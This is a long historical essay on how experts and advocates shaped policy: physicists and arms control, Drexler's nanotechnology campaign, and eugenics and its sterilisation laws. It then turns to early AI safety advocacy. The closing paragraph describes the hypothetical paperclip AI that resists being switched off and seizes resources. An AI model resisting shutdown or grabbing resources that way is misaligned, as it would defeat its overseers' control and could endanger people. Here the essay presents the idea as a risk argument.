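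In *Unarmed forces*, his book on these networks, Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews to argue that the networks sometimes played a crucial part in Soviet policy, mainly by strengthening moderate responses against hard-line ones. He thinks Soviet scientists had privileged access to their leaders, while American scientists had to compete with many other groups. Physics Today's favourable review, *Unarmed Forces*, gives a less certain account of that access and describes institutions in both countries as inclined to dismiss the scientists as amateurs. The archives could not settle every question, and they contained less than one might have hoped, according to interview notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*.

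Some Soviet scientists may have reached the same view without Pugwash. Andrei Sakharov's secret weapons work kept him away from foreign conferences, but in July 1967 he urged the Soviet leadership in a letter to accept an American proposal to halt missile defences. He knew enough about warheads to see how easily they could overwhelm a defence.

### Would the treaties have come anyway?

A reader of *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the concern that its author might have chosen Pugwash because it was one of the most successful examples of unofficial diplomacy, which would be survivorship bias. A more basic objection is that the American and Soviet governments had good reasons to sign treaties whatever the physicists told them.

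The first is parity. Until the late 1960s the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, and a freeze would have kept it behind. By the time the talks on strategic weapons began in November 1969, it had nearly caught up. The second is cost, which was a heavier burden on the smaller Soviet economy. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said in 1960 that missiles are not cucumbers, since one cannot eat them and a country needs only so many. The third is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought both governments close to war. Within ten months they had set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which ended tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

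The Cuban missile crisis probably explains why the United States and the Soviet Union signed the test ban in 1963 and not later. It does not explain where the proposal came from, because the two governments had been negotiating over it since 1958. Nuclear parity cannot explain the treaty either, because the United States still had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union.

Parity and cost are stronger explanations of the 1972 agreements, but they do not by themselves explain why the tightest limits fell on defences. SALT I, the agreement on offensive missiles signed the same day, froze the number of launchers but let both countries put several warheads on each missile. This is roughly what one would expect if the negotiators had accepted the strategists' argument about defences. But Soviet leaders may simply have wanted to stop an American system that they could not match.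 Richard Nixon also had trouble funding the system, which survived in the Senate in August 1969 only because the vice-president broke a tie.

The experts probably influenced what the 1972 agreements limited more than whether there were any agreements. They gave both governments a reason not to see a ban on defending their own cities as a concession. However, Soviet leaders were changing their minds in the same years that they were approaching nuclear parity with the United States, and without fuller records of their discussions nobody can say how much the experts and the approach of parity each contributed.

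Physicists had another chance to influence Soviet policy after March 1983, when Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for a missile shield partly in space. The Soviet committee that wrote to the Americans that year produced studies that advised against copying SDI and, as Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* recounts, recommended much cheaper countermeasures. In April 1985 Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists, a group founded by Manhattan Project veterans, told Soviet officials and scientists in Moscow that cuts in offensive missiles would destroy American political support for SDI. But Mikhail Gorbachev made limits on SDI a condition of other agreements until February 1987, so if Stone's advice had an effect, it took nearly two years to show.

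The clearest change was in the Soviet position on inspection. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, put earthquake detectors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. A treaty the next year let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile bases, which Stalin would never have allowed.

### Fallout protests and the Freeze

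Physicists and strategists mostly used an insider strategy, but two of the turning points came with mass protest. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered radioactive ash on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Fear of fallout spread, and parents learned that radioactive strontium from the tests was collecting in children's teeth. President Dwight Eisenhower was open to arms control but had his own ideas, such as sharing nuclear technology for peaceful uses, and at first he was not interested in halting tests. Protest in America and abroad made the test ban a higher priority for him.

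Experts then influenced how far the ban would go. Governments could detect tests in the air from a distance, but underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes. The two sides could not agree on how many inspections would be enough, so they left underground tests out of the treaty. The treaty dealt with fallout, which was what most people feared, and the protests faded. Testing moved underground, and the superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

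The second wave of protest began in 1980, when Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst who had studied at MIT, proposed a "Freeze", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal was simple enough to use as a protest slogan, unlike most of what the strategists had written. In June 1982 as many as a million people demonstrated in New York, and that autumn most of the states that held referendums on the Freeze voted for it. In Britain, women camped outside the Greenham Common air base to protest against American missiles there, and kept up a presence for 19 years.

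Reagan never accepted a freeze, but his administration, under pressure from the movement, began talks with the Soviets earlier than it had intended and hurried to develop its own proposals. Some historians see SDI as partly an answer to the Freeze, since it let Reagan offer a different way out of nuclear danger. If so, the protesters helped bring about the kind of system the physicists had spent twenty years opposing. The large agreements came only after Gorbachev took power in 1985, when the movement was already in decline.

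In both cases protest influenced when governments negotiated and which subjects they took up first. It had less influence on the terms, which depended on technical questions that few protesters could follow. The two strategies also overlapped, because scientists such as the chemist Linus Pauling supplied the public with much of its evidence about fallout.

### What is left of the treaties

In 1946 the scientists asked for a world authority that would own every uranium mine and leave no country with a bomb. Treaties over the next generation limited particular weapons, but arsenals kept growing. The superpowers had fewer than 20 warheads between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. By the mid-1980s the world had well over 50,000. Large cuts followed as the Cold War ended. Evangelista lists 24 arms control agreements between 1959 and 2010. The table shows what became of seven of them.

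| Agreement | What it limited | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Still in force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more countries | Still in force, though North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | United States withdrew in 2002 |
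| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Number of missile launchers | Five-year term ended in 1977 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear tests | Never entered into force |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range warheads and launchers | Term ended in February 2026 |

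Treaties with many members have lasted better than the agreements between Washington and Moscow. Washington's elite had once largely accepted the strategists' case against missile defence. But George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty, arguing that it belonged to the Cold War and kept America from defending itself against smaller enemies. In May 2025 Donald Trump announced plans for the Golden Dome, a missile shield over the whole United States.

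## The failed campaign for molecular nanotechnology

The Fabians, Hayek's economists, the conservative lawyers and the nuclear physicists got at least part of what they wanted, so a study of them alone would suffer from survivorship bias. The campaign for molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building objects atom by atom, mostly failed. It had a founder with a grand vision, a widely read book, an institute, private donors and a sympathetic senator. In 2000 the US government started a large programme with "nanotechnology" in its name, but the money went mainly to chemistry and materials science, and leading scientists dismissed the original idea.

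### Drexler's assemblers

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at MIT, began as an enthusiast for space colonies. In 1981 he argued in a scientific paper that chemists could design proteins to work as tiny machines, then use those machines to build better ones. He presented the idea to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986).

The book's central machine was the assembler. In a passage that his allies Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle later quoted in their book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler described it as a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. Instructions on a tape direct the arm, conveyors bring it groups of atoms, and each group bonds to the unfinished object on contact. Drexler expected assemblers to be fast, since some enzymes already process almost a million molecules a second.

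Even at that speed, one assembler would be too slow to be useful. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so an assembler that added a million atoms a second would take more than a billion years to make a gram. But if assemblers first built copies of themselves, 44 doublings would produce enough of them to make it in an hour.

Both the promise and the danger therefore came from self-copying. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) listed the book's hopes as manufacturing without pollution, something close to immortality, and the colonisation of the solar system. Drexler also warned that escaped replicators could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this scenario grey goo.

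Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, set up the Foresight Institute in California in 1986. According to Stewart Brand, who joined its board of advisers, they wanted a forum for debating the hazards of nanotechnology before it arrived. Some of its supporters also belonged to the groups and mailing lists that later spread early worries about AI. The historian Patrick McCray calls Drexler a "visioneer", a visionary who goes beyond speculation to produce detailed designs and projects (Times Higher Education, *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray*). In *California's Visioneers* (McCray 2012), he notes that such visions attracted privately funded institutes and money from technology entrepreneurs.

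### How the word reached Washington

The institute held its first conference in October 1989, with 150 invited participants. *1989*, the Foresight Institute's history of the meeting, says they came from universities and from companies such as IBM, AT&T Bell Labs and DuPont, which also helped pay for it. Several speakers addressed the dangers of the technology. Drexler warned that the United States might fall behind because Japan had already made molecular engineering a national priority.

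In June 1992, six years after his book appeared, Drexler testified before a Senate subcommittee led by Al Gore. He presented nanotechnology as a cleaner way to manufacture, and Gore was enthusiastic. The same year, Drexler published *Nanosystems*, a technical book based on his MIT doctoral thesis.

Many scientists were already hostile. *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) referred to "today's cult of Nanotechnology", and McCray (2005), in *Will Small be Beautiful?*, quotes another critic who preferred "nanoreligion". Meanwhile, laboratory researchers were making the subject respectable. In a 1990 paper, two IBM scientists reported spelling out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms.

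In the mid-1990s Mihail Roco, a mechanical engineer, began promoting a nanotechnology research programme without the extravagant claims. President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and by 2004 federal agencies were spending almost $1 billion a year on the field. The official definition covered work on structures between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), which included much ordinary chemistry and materials science. By 2005 the main products were stain-resistant trousers and improved cosmetics.

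McCray credits Drexler and his allies with bringing nanotechnology to policymakers' attention. The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, went further, arguing that politicians believed they were paying for his kind of nanotechnology. Some may have believed this, but Roco's lobbying, the new microscopes and fear of foreign competition would probably have produced a similar programme without Drexler, perhaps under another name.

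In April 2000 Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had spoken at the 1989 conference, published an essay in *Wired* on the dangers of self-replicating technology. That spring Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University, was among the scientists who briefed senators on nanotechnology (AIP, *Senate Science and Technology Caucus Holds Briefing on Nanotechnology*, 2000). In September 2001 Smalley argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* then introduced a much larger audience to the idea of swarms of nanomachines that kill people.

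The Foresight Institute still had access to Congress. Peterson testified at a House hearing in April 2003 on a bill to put the programme into law. An early version of the bill called for a study of molecular manufacturing, Drexler's newer name for his idea. The act that George W. Bush signed that December called instead for a study of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules come together without a machine to position them.

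### The exchange with Smalley

Two days before Bush signed the act, *Chemical & Engineering News* published four letters between Drexler and Smalley. They started with two objections Smalley had raised in 2001. The first, which he called the fat fingers problem, was that an atom in a chemical reaction interacts with many neighbours. To control the reaction fully, a machine would need a separate "finger" for each atom, and because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would not all fit into the tiny space. The second, the sticky fingers problem, was that an atom would often bond to the finger holding it and not come off.

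Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would hold a reactive molecule and bring it to the right place, and ordinary chemical forces would complete the reaction, as they do in enzymes and in ribosomes, the parts of cells that build proteins.

Smalley agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry, but said the ones we know work in water and cannot make steel, a silicon crystal or most other materials of modern technology. If Drexler had in mind something like an enzyme that worked without water, he wanted to know what it was.

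Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. In a test tube, molecules collide at random, so chemists depend on some sites being more reactive than others. In what he called machine-phase chemistry, a device would bring two molecules together at a chosen spot and keep other molecules away, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. He predicted a million operations a second, with the reliability of a computer's switches. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could change the molecules, their positions or the neighbouring groups of atoms, or choose something else to build.

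Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He thought very few reactions could work reliably. He ended by describing Houston schoolchildren who feared a future full of nanobots, and told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

Drexler won the argument about fingers, since Smalley had attacked a design that Drexler had not proposed. The Foresight Institute overstated Smalley's remark about enzymes by presenting it as agreement that assemblers could do precise chemistry. Smalley said in the same letter that such chemistry needs water. His serious objection was the final one, that the list of reliable reactions is short. Testing that requires experiments, and in 2003 Drexler had mostly calculations.

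### Where the dispute stands

The study that Congress had ordered appeared in 2006. The National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or versatile such manufacturing might become. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) still found little consensus about whether it was feasible.

The best evidence came in 2026 from CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on silicon (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp needle over a surface, but they replaced the needle with a flat silicon chip and used tall molecules standing on the surface below as tools.

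First they removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip, which left two silicon atoms ready to bond. Then they knocked a protective iodine atom off one of the tools to expose a reactive pair of carbon atoms. With the voltage off, they moved the chip towards the tool in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until a carbon atom bonded to the silicon. When they pulled the chip away, the tool's bond to the carbon broke and the pair stayed on the chip. So although the carbon did stick to the tool, as Smalley had expected, the tool could still release it.

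The first placement worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The team arranged nine pairs of atoms in an X and made four-atom chains by joining new pairs to old ones. The hardest step they reported worked only 84 per cent of the time.

In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon without preparing the site. It left carbon behind in only 54 per cent of attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. A redesigned tool with carbon in place of a single germanium atom removed silicon in all 163 attempts. These results support Drexler's claim that chemists can correct a wrong reaction by changing the tool or the surroundings. At least for these few reactions, Smalley was wrong that most attempts would cause unintended reactions.

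The work is still very far from a factory. If each step succeeds 93 per cent of the time, a nine-step pattern comes out right about half the time (0.93⁹ = 0.52), and a thousand-step device almost never does. An even chance of completing a thousand steps would require each to succeed about 99.93 per cent of the time, unless the builder can find and repair mistakes. Each tool delivers only one pair of carbon atoms before the researchers move to a fresh one. They placed the atoms at −269°C, using a microscope vastly larger than anything it built. Damian Allis, a chemist on the team, suggested in a post quoted by Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) that the controversy over feasibility might be over. That is fair for the basic operation, but Smalley may still be right that there are few useful reactions.

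### Why the campaign failed

The simplest explanation for the campaign's failure is that the idea was premature. According to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, Drexler predicted in 1986 that assemblers would arrive in 30 years. Forty years later, researchers can place a few dozen atoms. The physicist Richard Jones argues in Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter* that Drexler's followers underestimated the practical difficulties and learned the wrong lesson from biology. Inside a cell, everything jostles constantly and surfaces stick together, so living things rely on molecules that assemble themselves and change shape rather than on rigid arms and gears. Chemists whose approach was closer to biology's have made molecular motors and structures out of DNA.

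Jones doubts that American politics held the field back, because young scientists gain by proving a Nobel laureate wrong, the debate was milder outside the United States, and China could have built assemblers if they were easy to make. The comparison with other countries is useful but imperfect, because many governments modelled their programmes on the American one. The Canadian company's history also suggests that money mattered. The company grew out of Nanofactory Corporation, which existed by 2008, and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017, according to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote both 2026 papers, and the Canadian government helped fund the carbon work. With similar support in 2000, Drexler's allies might have reached this point sooner, but they probably would not have built a working assembler.

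Drexler's supporters often attribute scientists' hostility to him to fear for their own funding. Smalley did believe that talk of disaster threatened public support for nanotechnology. Foresight Institute's *Part I* says scientists did not want people to expect miracle machines from them, or to blame them for dangers they thought impossible. But the insults began about ten years before the national programme, so fear for its budget cannot explain them. That fear better explains why a chemist as eminent as Smalley bothered to attack Drexler publicly after 2000.

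Drexler tried to calm fears of grey goo. By 2003 he was describing desktop factories instead of roaming swarms of machines. In 2004 he published a paper arguing that large-scale molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines (*Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths*, 2004). He called grey goo "an obsolete distraction" in Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, but by then Congress had already passed the act.

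Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, puts more weight on the order in which the advocates acted. He studied several young fields for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, partly to learn how to fund research on the risks of advanced AI. He found that advocates of both nanotechnology and cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them) sought popular attention before doing much technical work, and were dismissive of the scientists whose help they needed. Those scientists then worked to keep the advocates out.

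Muehlhauser says he is very unsure how much this mattered, since doubts about feasibility might explain the slow growth of both fields. Comparing nanotechnology with cryonics cannot settle the question, because most experts doubted both. His account of bioethics is more helpful. In 1972 no American medical school required a course in medical ethics. Philosophers and theologians took up the subject, with perhaps $10 million to $20 million from donors and other funders by the end of the 1970s, and 84 per cent of schools required a course by 1984. Doctors had neglected medical ethics, but chemists already studied how to make molecules, so Drexler was an outsider in a field full of confident experts.

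Hayek expected ideas to win once journalists, novelists and other intellectuals took them up. Drexler reached many such people, along with a future vice-president. But the decision that mattered was who would get research grants, and officials turned to established scientists when making it, as Haas's theory of epistemic communities would predict. Popular attention probably hurt Drexler's standing with those scientists, though more tact on his part would not have made up for the lack of experiments.

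The campaign did influence some people. The statistician Cosma Shalizi believed in Drexler's vision when writing the first version of the online notebook entry *Nanotechnology* (1995), but had given up on it by 2004. Shalizi still thinks that without that vision, real nanotechnology would have come later or not at all. This probably gives the vision too much credit, given how much the new microscopes had already made possible. But Smalley himself told Drexler in 2003 that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own work in nanotechnology.

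## Eugenics and the spread of a false idea among elites

Leading scientists kept Drexler's idea out of American policy, but from about 1900 to 1940 many eminent biologists, statisticians, economists and doctors promoted eugenics, the project of improving human heredity by controlling who has children. Governments sterilised hundreds of thousands of people because of it. Eugenicists wrongly believed that poverty, crime and low intelligence came mostly from simple inherited defects.

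### From Galton's lecture to college courses

Francis Galton, an English statistician and half-cousin of Charles Darwin, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. In his lecture *Eugenics*, Galton (1904) proposed that people first study the subject as an academic question, then consider it as practical policy, and finally take it into the national conscience "like a new religion". He wanted the academic work to come first because he thought hasty action would raise false hopes and discredit the science. He gave the lecture at the London School of Economics, whose founder Sidney Webb was also a eugenicist. The *Pall Mall Gazette*, in a comment reprinted with the lecture, reported that Galton had just given the University of London £1,500 for a research fellowship.

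The Eugenics Education Society began in London in 1907. By 1914 it had more than 1,000 members, including doctors, politicians, teachers and clergy, according to Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues (2026), in *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*. It avoided religious quarrels, and when it reissued some of Galton's early essays, it left out a chapter questioning whether prayer works, according to *Christianity and Eugenics*. It also courted scientists. During the First World War it paid Ronald Fisher, later one of the century's great statisticians, £100 a year for a quarter of his time. Its first policy success was the Mental Deficiency Act of 1913, which let officials indefinitely confine people they labelled "feeble-minded", though a royal commission had already recommended something similar in 1908.

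The Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, was the centre of the American movement. The biologist Charles Davenport persuaded Mary Harriman, a railway magnate's widow, to found it in 1910. She later gave it to the Carnegie Institution of Washington with an endowment of $500,000, according to the DNA Learning Center's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office*. John D. Rockefeller also contributed. *The science of eugenics and sex life*, a popular manual of the time by Hadden, Robinson and Melendy, listed the Office's directors, who included the inventor Alexander Graham Bell, the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan and the economist Irving Fisher. Despite this prestige, the Office was cheap, with a net cost of roughly $1,000 a month over 29 years.

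By 1928 American colleges offered 376 courses on eugenics, as Leonard (2005) notes in *Eugenics and Economics in the Progressive Era*. Irving Fisher and Frank Fetter included eugenics in their economics textbooks, and Leonard quotes eugenic arguments from six presidents of the American Economic Association. In *The Intellectual Legacy of Progressive Economics*, Steinbaum and Weisberger (2017) dispute his broader judgment of the period's reformers but accept that the profession's founders held such views.

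### Sterilisation and immigration laws

Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907, three years before the Record Office opened. A prison doctor there had been sterilising inmates since 1899, so the idea did not need a national campaign to reach a legislature. The Office's influence is easier to trace in later laws. Courts had struck down several early acts, and in 1922 the Office's superintendent, Harry Laughlin, published a model law designed to survive a legal challenge. Virginia based a 1924 act on it and chose Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution, as the test case. Officials said that Buck, her mother and her baby daughter were all feeble-minded.

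In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation act by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough", referring to Carrie Buck, her mother and her daughter, who later made her school's honour roll. The Court accepted Virginia's assertion that experience had shown heredity to play an important part in insanity and imbecility, which nobody had seriously contested. The historian Paul Lombardo later found that Buck's lawyer was a former director of the institution that sought to sterilise her, and that he had called no witnesses for her.

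Other states then copied Virginia's wording, according to Teaching American History's introduction to *Buck v. Bell*. Germany's 1933 law also drew on Laughlin's model, according to the archive of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Denmark had passed a sterilisation law in 1929, and Norway and Sweden followed in the mid-1930s. Swedish supporters such as the economist Gunnar Myrdal rejected racism and saw sterilisation as part of planning a welfare state.

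| Place | Period | People sterilised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1907 to the 1970s | More than 60,000, or almost 70,000 | Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory; Teaching American History |
| California alone | Same period | About 20,000 | Teaching American History |
| Germany | From 1933 | More than 400,000 | Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory |
| Sweden | 1941 to 1975 | More than 60,000, over 90 per cent of them women | Leonard |

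The Swedish total includes women who wanted the operation, so it overstates the number whom officials forced or pressed into it.

Eugenicists also campaigned against immigration. Laughlin advised the congressional committee behind the Immigration Act of 1924, which set low quotas for southern and eastern Europeans. Their arrivals fell from about 730,000 a year in the decade before the First World War to about 20,000 a year after the Act. Congress would probably have restricted immigration anyway. It had excluded Chinese labourers in 1882, a year before Galton coined the word "eugenics", and many trade unionists wanted less competition for jobs. But eugenicists gave politicians a supposedly scientific reason to treat some Europeans as worse than others.

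### What the eugenicists got wrong

Davenport and his colleagues collected hundreds of family trees and marked which relatives had a trait. If it recurred in the pattern that Gregor Mendel had found in peas, they concluded that a single pair of genes caused it. This method works for albinism, but "feeble-mindedness" covered many different conditions, some of them not genetic. Other supposed traits, such as "shiftlessness", were little more than insults, and Davenport even proposed a genetic basis for love of the sea.

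Family trees also cannot separate genes from upbringing, since poverty, poor schooling and speaking French all run in families. Some of the data were also bad. The psychologist Henry Goddard's bestseller *The Kallikak Family* (1912) traced feeble-mindedness through generations of one family, but later researchers found embellishment and fabrication in his work.

The case against immigrants rested on an equally weak inference. Francis Amasa Walker, the first president of the American Economic Association, noticed that old forecasts of the American population in 1840 and 1850 had proved accurate, even though they assumed little immigration and there had been a great deal. He concluded that immigrants had caused earlier settlers to have fewer children. Critics replied that the birth rate had begun to fall well before immigration rose, as people moved to cities and married later.

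Even if one gene had caused feeble-mindedness, sterilisation would have worked slowly. Suppose that one person in 100 has a condition that requires a faulty gene from both parents. With random mating, one in ten of all copies of the gene must then be faulty, since 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. About 18 people in 100 carry a single faulty copy and are healthy. Nine-tenths of the faulty copies are therefore in people whom no sterilisation law would touch. If *q* is the faulty share and nobody with the condition has children, the share after *n* generations is:

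*q* ÷ (1 + *nq*)

After one generation the share falls from 0.1 to 0.091, and the condition affects 0.83 per cent of people instead of 1 per cent. In 1917 the Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett calculated that it would take 22 generations to reduce this to one person in 1,000, another 68 to reach one in 10,000, and another 216 to reach one in 100,000, for a total of about 8,000 years. Punnett was a eugenicist who wanted to find the healthy carriers and restrict their reproduction too, but opponents of sterilisation used his figures in their arguments.

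Ronald Fisher replied in 1924 that the same assumptions gave a fall of 17.4 per cent in the first generation and over 40 per cent in three. *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) describes how the renamed Eugenics Society distributed thousands of copies of this argument. Its president asked Fisher for a pamphlet that was "rather difficult to understand", with a formula or two, to impress doctors.

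The doctors were skeptical. Alfred Tredgold, a psychiatrist who had spent years with patients and their families, estimated that only about one in 20 certified "defectives" had a parent who was also certified. Under Fisher's assumptions, the proportion would be nearly one in five (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). By the end of 1930, the Society had dropped the figure from its pamphlet.

### Why the British campaign failed

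In July 1931 Archibald Church, a Labour MP, asked the Commons for permission to introduce the Society's bill for voluntary sterilisation. He admitted that he saw it as "merely a first step" towards a compulsory law, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Hyacinth Morgan, a doctor and fellow Labour MP, called it "anti-working class legislation" and blamed much mental deficiency on poverty, poor food and bad midwifery. The House refused by 167 votes to 89, and 130 of the 167 who voted against it were Labour members.

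The Society then tried to win over the labour movement. Members of its council had helped to pay for the sterilisation of a working man with deformed hands and feet. The Society's secretary, C. P. Blacker, drafted a letter for the man to send to newspapers, which said the Society wanted to make available to the poor what was now the privilege of the rich. A magazine printed the letter in 1932, and the Society turned it into a leaflet. In 1937 the Liberal MP Francis Acland quoted the letter's phrase about the rich and the poor to the Commons as the words of a victim of hereditary deformity, as Hansard's *Voluntary sterilisation* records.

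By then much of the British establishment was on the Society's side. A government committee had unanimously recommended voluntary sterilisation in 1934, and the Royal Colleges of Physicians and Surgeons, the County Councils Association and a national conference of Labour women all supported it. But the campaign failed. The health minister, Kingsley Wood, did not introduce a bill, saying that doctors were still divided and that many people had religious objections.

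Labour's votes were the most direct cause of the defeat in 1931, but they are hard to separate from Catholic influence because many Labour MPs represented Catholic workers. Pope Pius XI had condemned eugenic sterilisation seven months before the vote. David Logan, who argued from Church teaching in 1937, was one of the two MPs who counted the votes for the bill's opponents. The American South provides better evidence of the Church's influence. Alabama and Mississippi passed sterilisation laws, while neighbouring Louisiana, with its large Catholic population, rejected several bills. Leonard notes that eugenic ideas were influential in nearly all non-Catholic Western countries.

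The Nazi example cannot explain the vote in 1931, because Hitler was not yet in power. In 1937 one opponent joked that the Germans had sterilised their whole population, who could now say only "Heil Hitler". But another, D. N. Pritt, thought German practice was too indecent to be a fair guide to what a civilised country would do. The Nazis' crimes did more to discredit eugenics after the war, but Sweden kept its sterilisation law until 1975 and North Carolina kept its programme until 1977.

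American campaigners could lose in some of the 48 state legislatures and still win in others, whereas British campaigners had only one Parliament. Wood thought small groups of enthusiasts had secured several of the American laws without much public demand. The laws mostly applied to people in institutions, who had little political power, and American workers had no large party of their own to block such laws.

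Scientific criticism probably helped to keep British doctors divided, but it did not end eugenics. Daniel Kevles's history *In the Name of Eugenics* (1985) gives a large role to British biologists such as J. B. S. Haldane and Lancelot Hogben, who attacked the cruder forms of eugenics from the 1920s. In 1938 the psychiatrist Lionel Penrose published a survey of patients at Colchester showing that mental deficiency had many causes, both genetic and environmental. Yet Aylward and colleagues point out that eugenicists often adapted to better genetics. According to *Race biology*, the zoologist Nils von Hofsten was mainly responsible for Sweden's wider sterilisation law of 1941, although he had written a balanced genetics textbook and criticised American extremists.

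### Why so many experts agreed

A well-read person in the 1920s could have cited several authorities for the view that feeble-mindedness was a simple inherited trait, but many of them relied on the same evidence. Edward East, a Harvard geneticist, took the claim from the psychologist Goddard. Punnett, a Cambridge geneticist, based his calculation on East's article. When Fisher, a leading statistician, corrected Punnett, he used Goddard's data, which the president of the Eugenics Society had supplied. So their agreement added little to Goddard's original claim, and Goddard was an unreliable source.

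Suppose each expert is twice as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false. If ten experts investigate separately and all endorse the claim, their agreement multiplies the odds in its favour by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If nine of them are repeating the first, the odds only double.

The same people also filled several roles. Davenport and Laughlin collected the family trees, trained the field workers and promoted the laws, and Laughlin then gave expert evidence against Carrie Buck, whom he had never met. Von Hofsten wrote popular articles in favour of sterilisation and reviewed applications for it. When an idea's funders, teachers and reviewers belong to one network, its acceptance by elites is poor evidence that it is true. Networks also form around true ideas, so the overlap is not evidence that the idea is false.

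Criticism from people with different methods or interests was more informative, even when they supported eugenics. In 1913 David Heron, who worked in a rival eugenics laboratory in London, published a damaging attack on the American data about feeble-mindedness. In 1935 the Carnegie Institution asked outside scientists to review the Record Office. They judged its files unsatisfactory for studying human genetics, and the office closed in 1939.

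Public agreement also hid some private doubt. In 1934 a member of Britain's Genetical Society, with Nazi claims about Jewish blood in mind, proposed letting its committee comment publicly on press claims about heredity. Haldane, the Society's president, privately sympathised but feared splitting it. The members rejected the proposal ten to five.

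## How AI safety ideas reached governments, 2000 to 2023

The campaign for AI safety began on email lists, among people few professors had heard of, whereas eugenics began among eminent scientists. Yet in autumn 2023 the American president ordered AI companies to report safety tests to the government, and 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

People feared advanced AI before anyone campaigned about it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people, as Wang (2024) notes in *Contesting AI Safety*. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that people would stop at nothing to be the first to build superhuman machines, as Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable*. But neither Wiener nor Vinge set up an organisation to address the danger.

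### From email lists to an Oxford institute

In the 1990s the Extropians, a group of libertarian-leaning technology enthusiasts, ran a mailing list about the future of humanity. Its members included Eric Drexler of the nanotechnology campaign, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American teenager, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. Much of today's debate about AI and human extinction was under way there by 1996, according to *A double feature on the Extropians*, an essay drawn from the list's archive.

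On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky posted to the list a plan for reaching the singularity, the point at which machines begin to improve themselves faster than people can follow. That July, aged 20, he started the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Timelines Wiki, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). The internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins and his wife Sabine paid for it. The institute first aimed to build a superhuman AI, but Yudkowsky then realised that such a machine would not necessarily follow human morality, and the institute turned to reducing the danger (Timelines Wiki, *Timeline of AI safety*).

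In the central argument, engineers give a very capable machine the goal of making paperclips. The machine has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because that would mean fewer paperclips, and a reason to take over whatever materials and energy it can reach. Almost any other goal would give it the same two reasons. This could end badly even if the machine hated nobody. Bostrom used the paperclip example in a 2003 philosophy paper.

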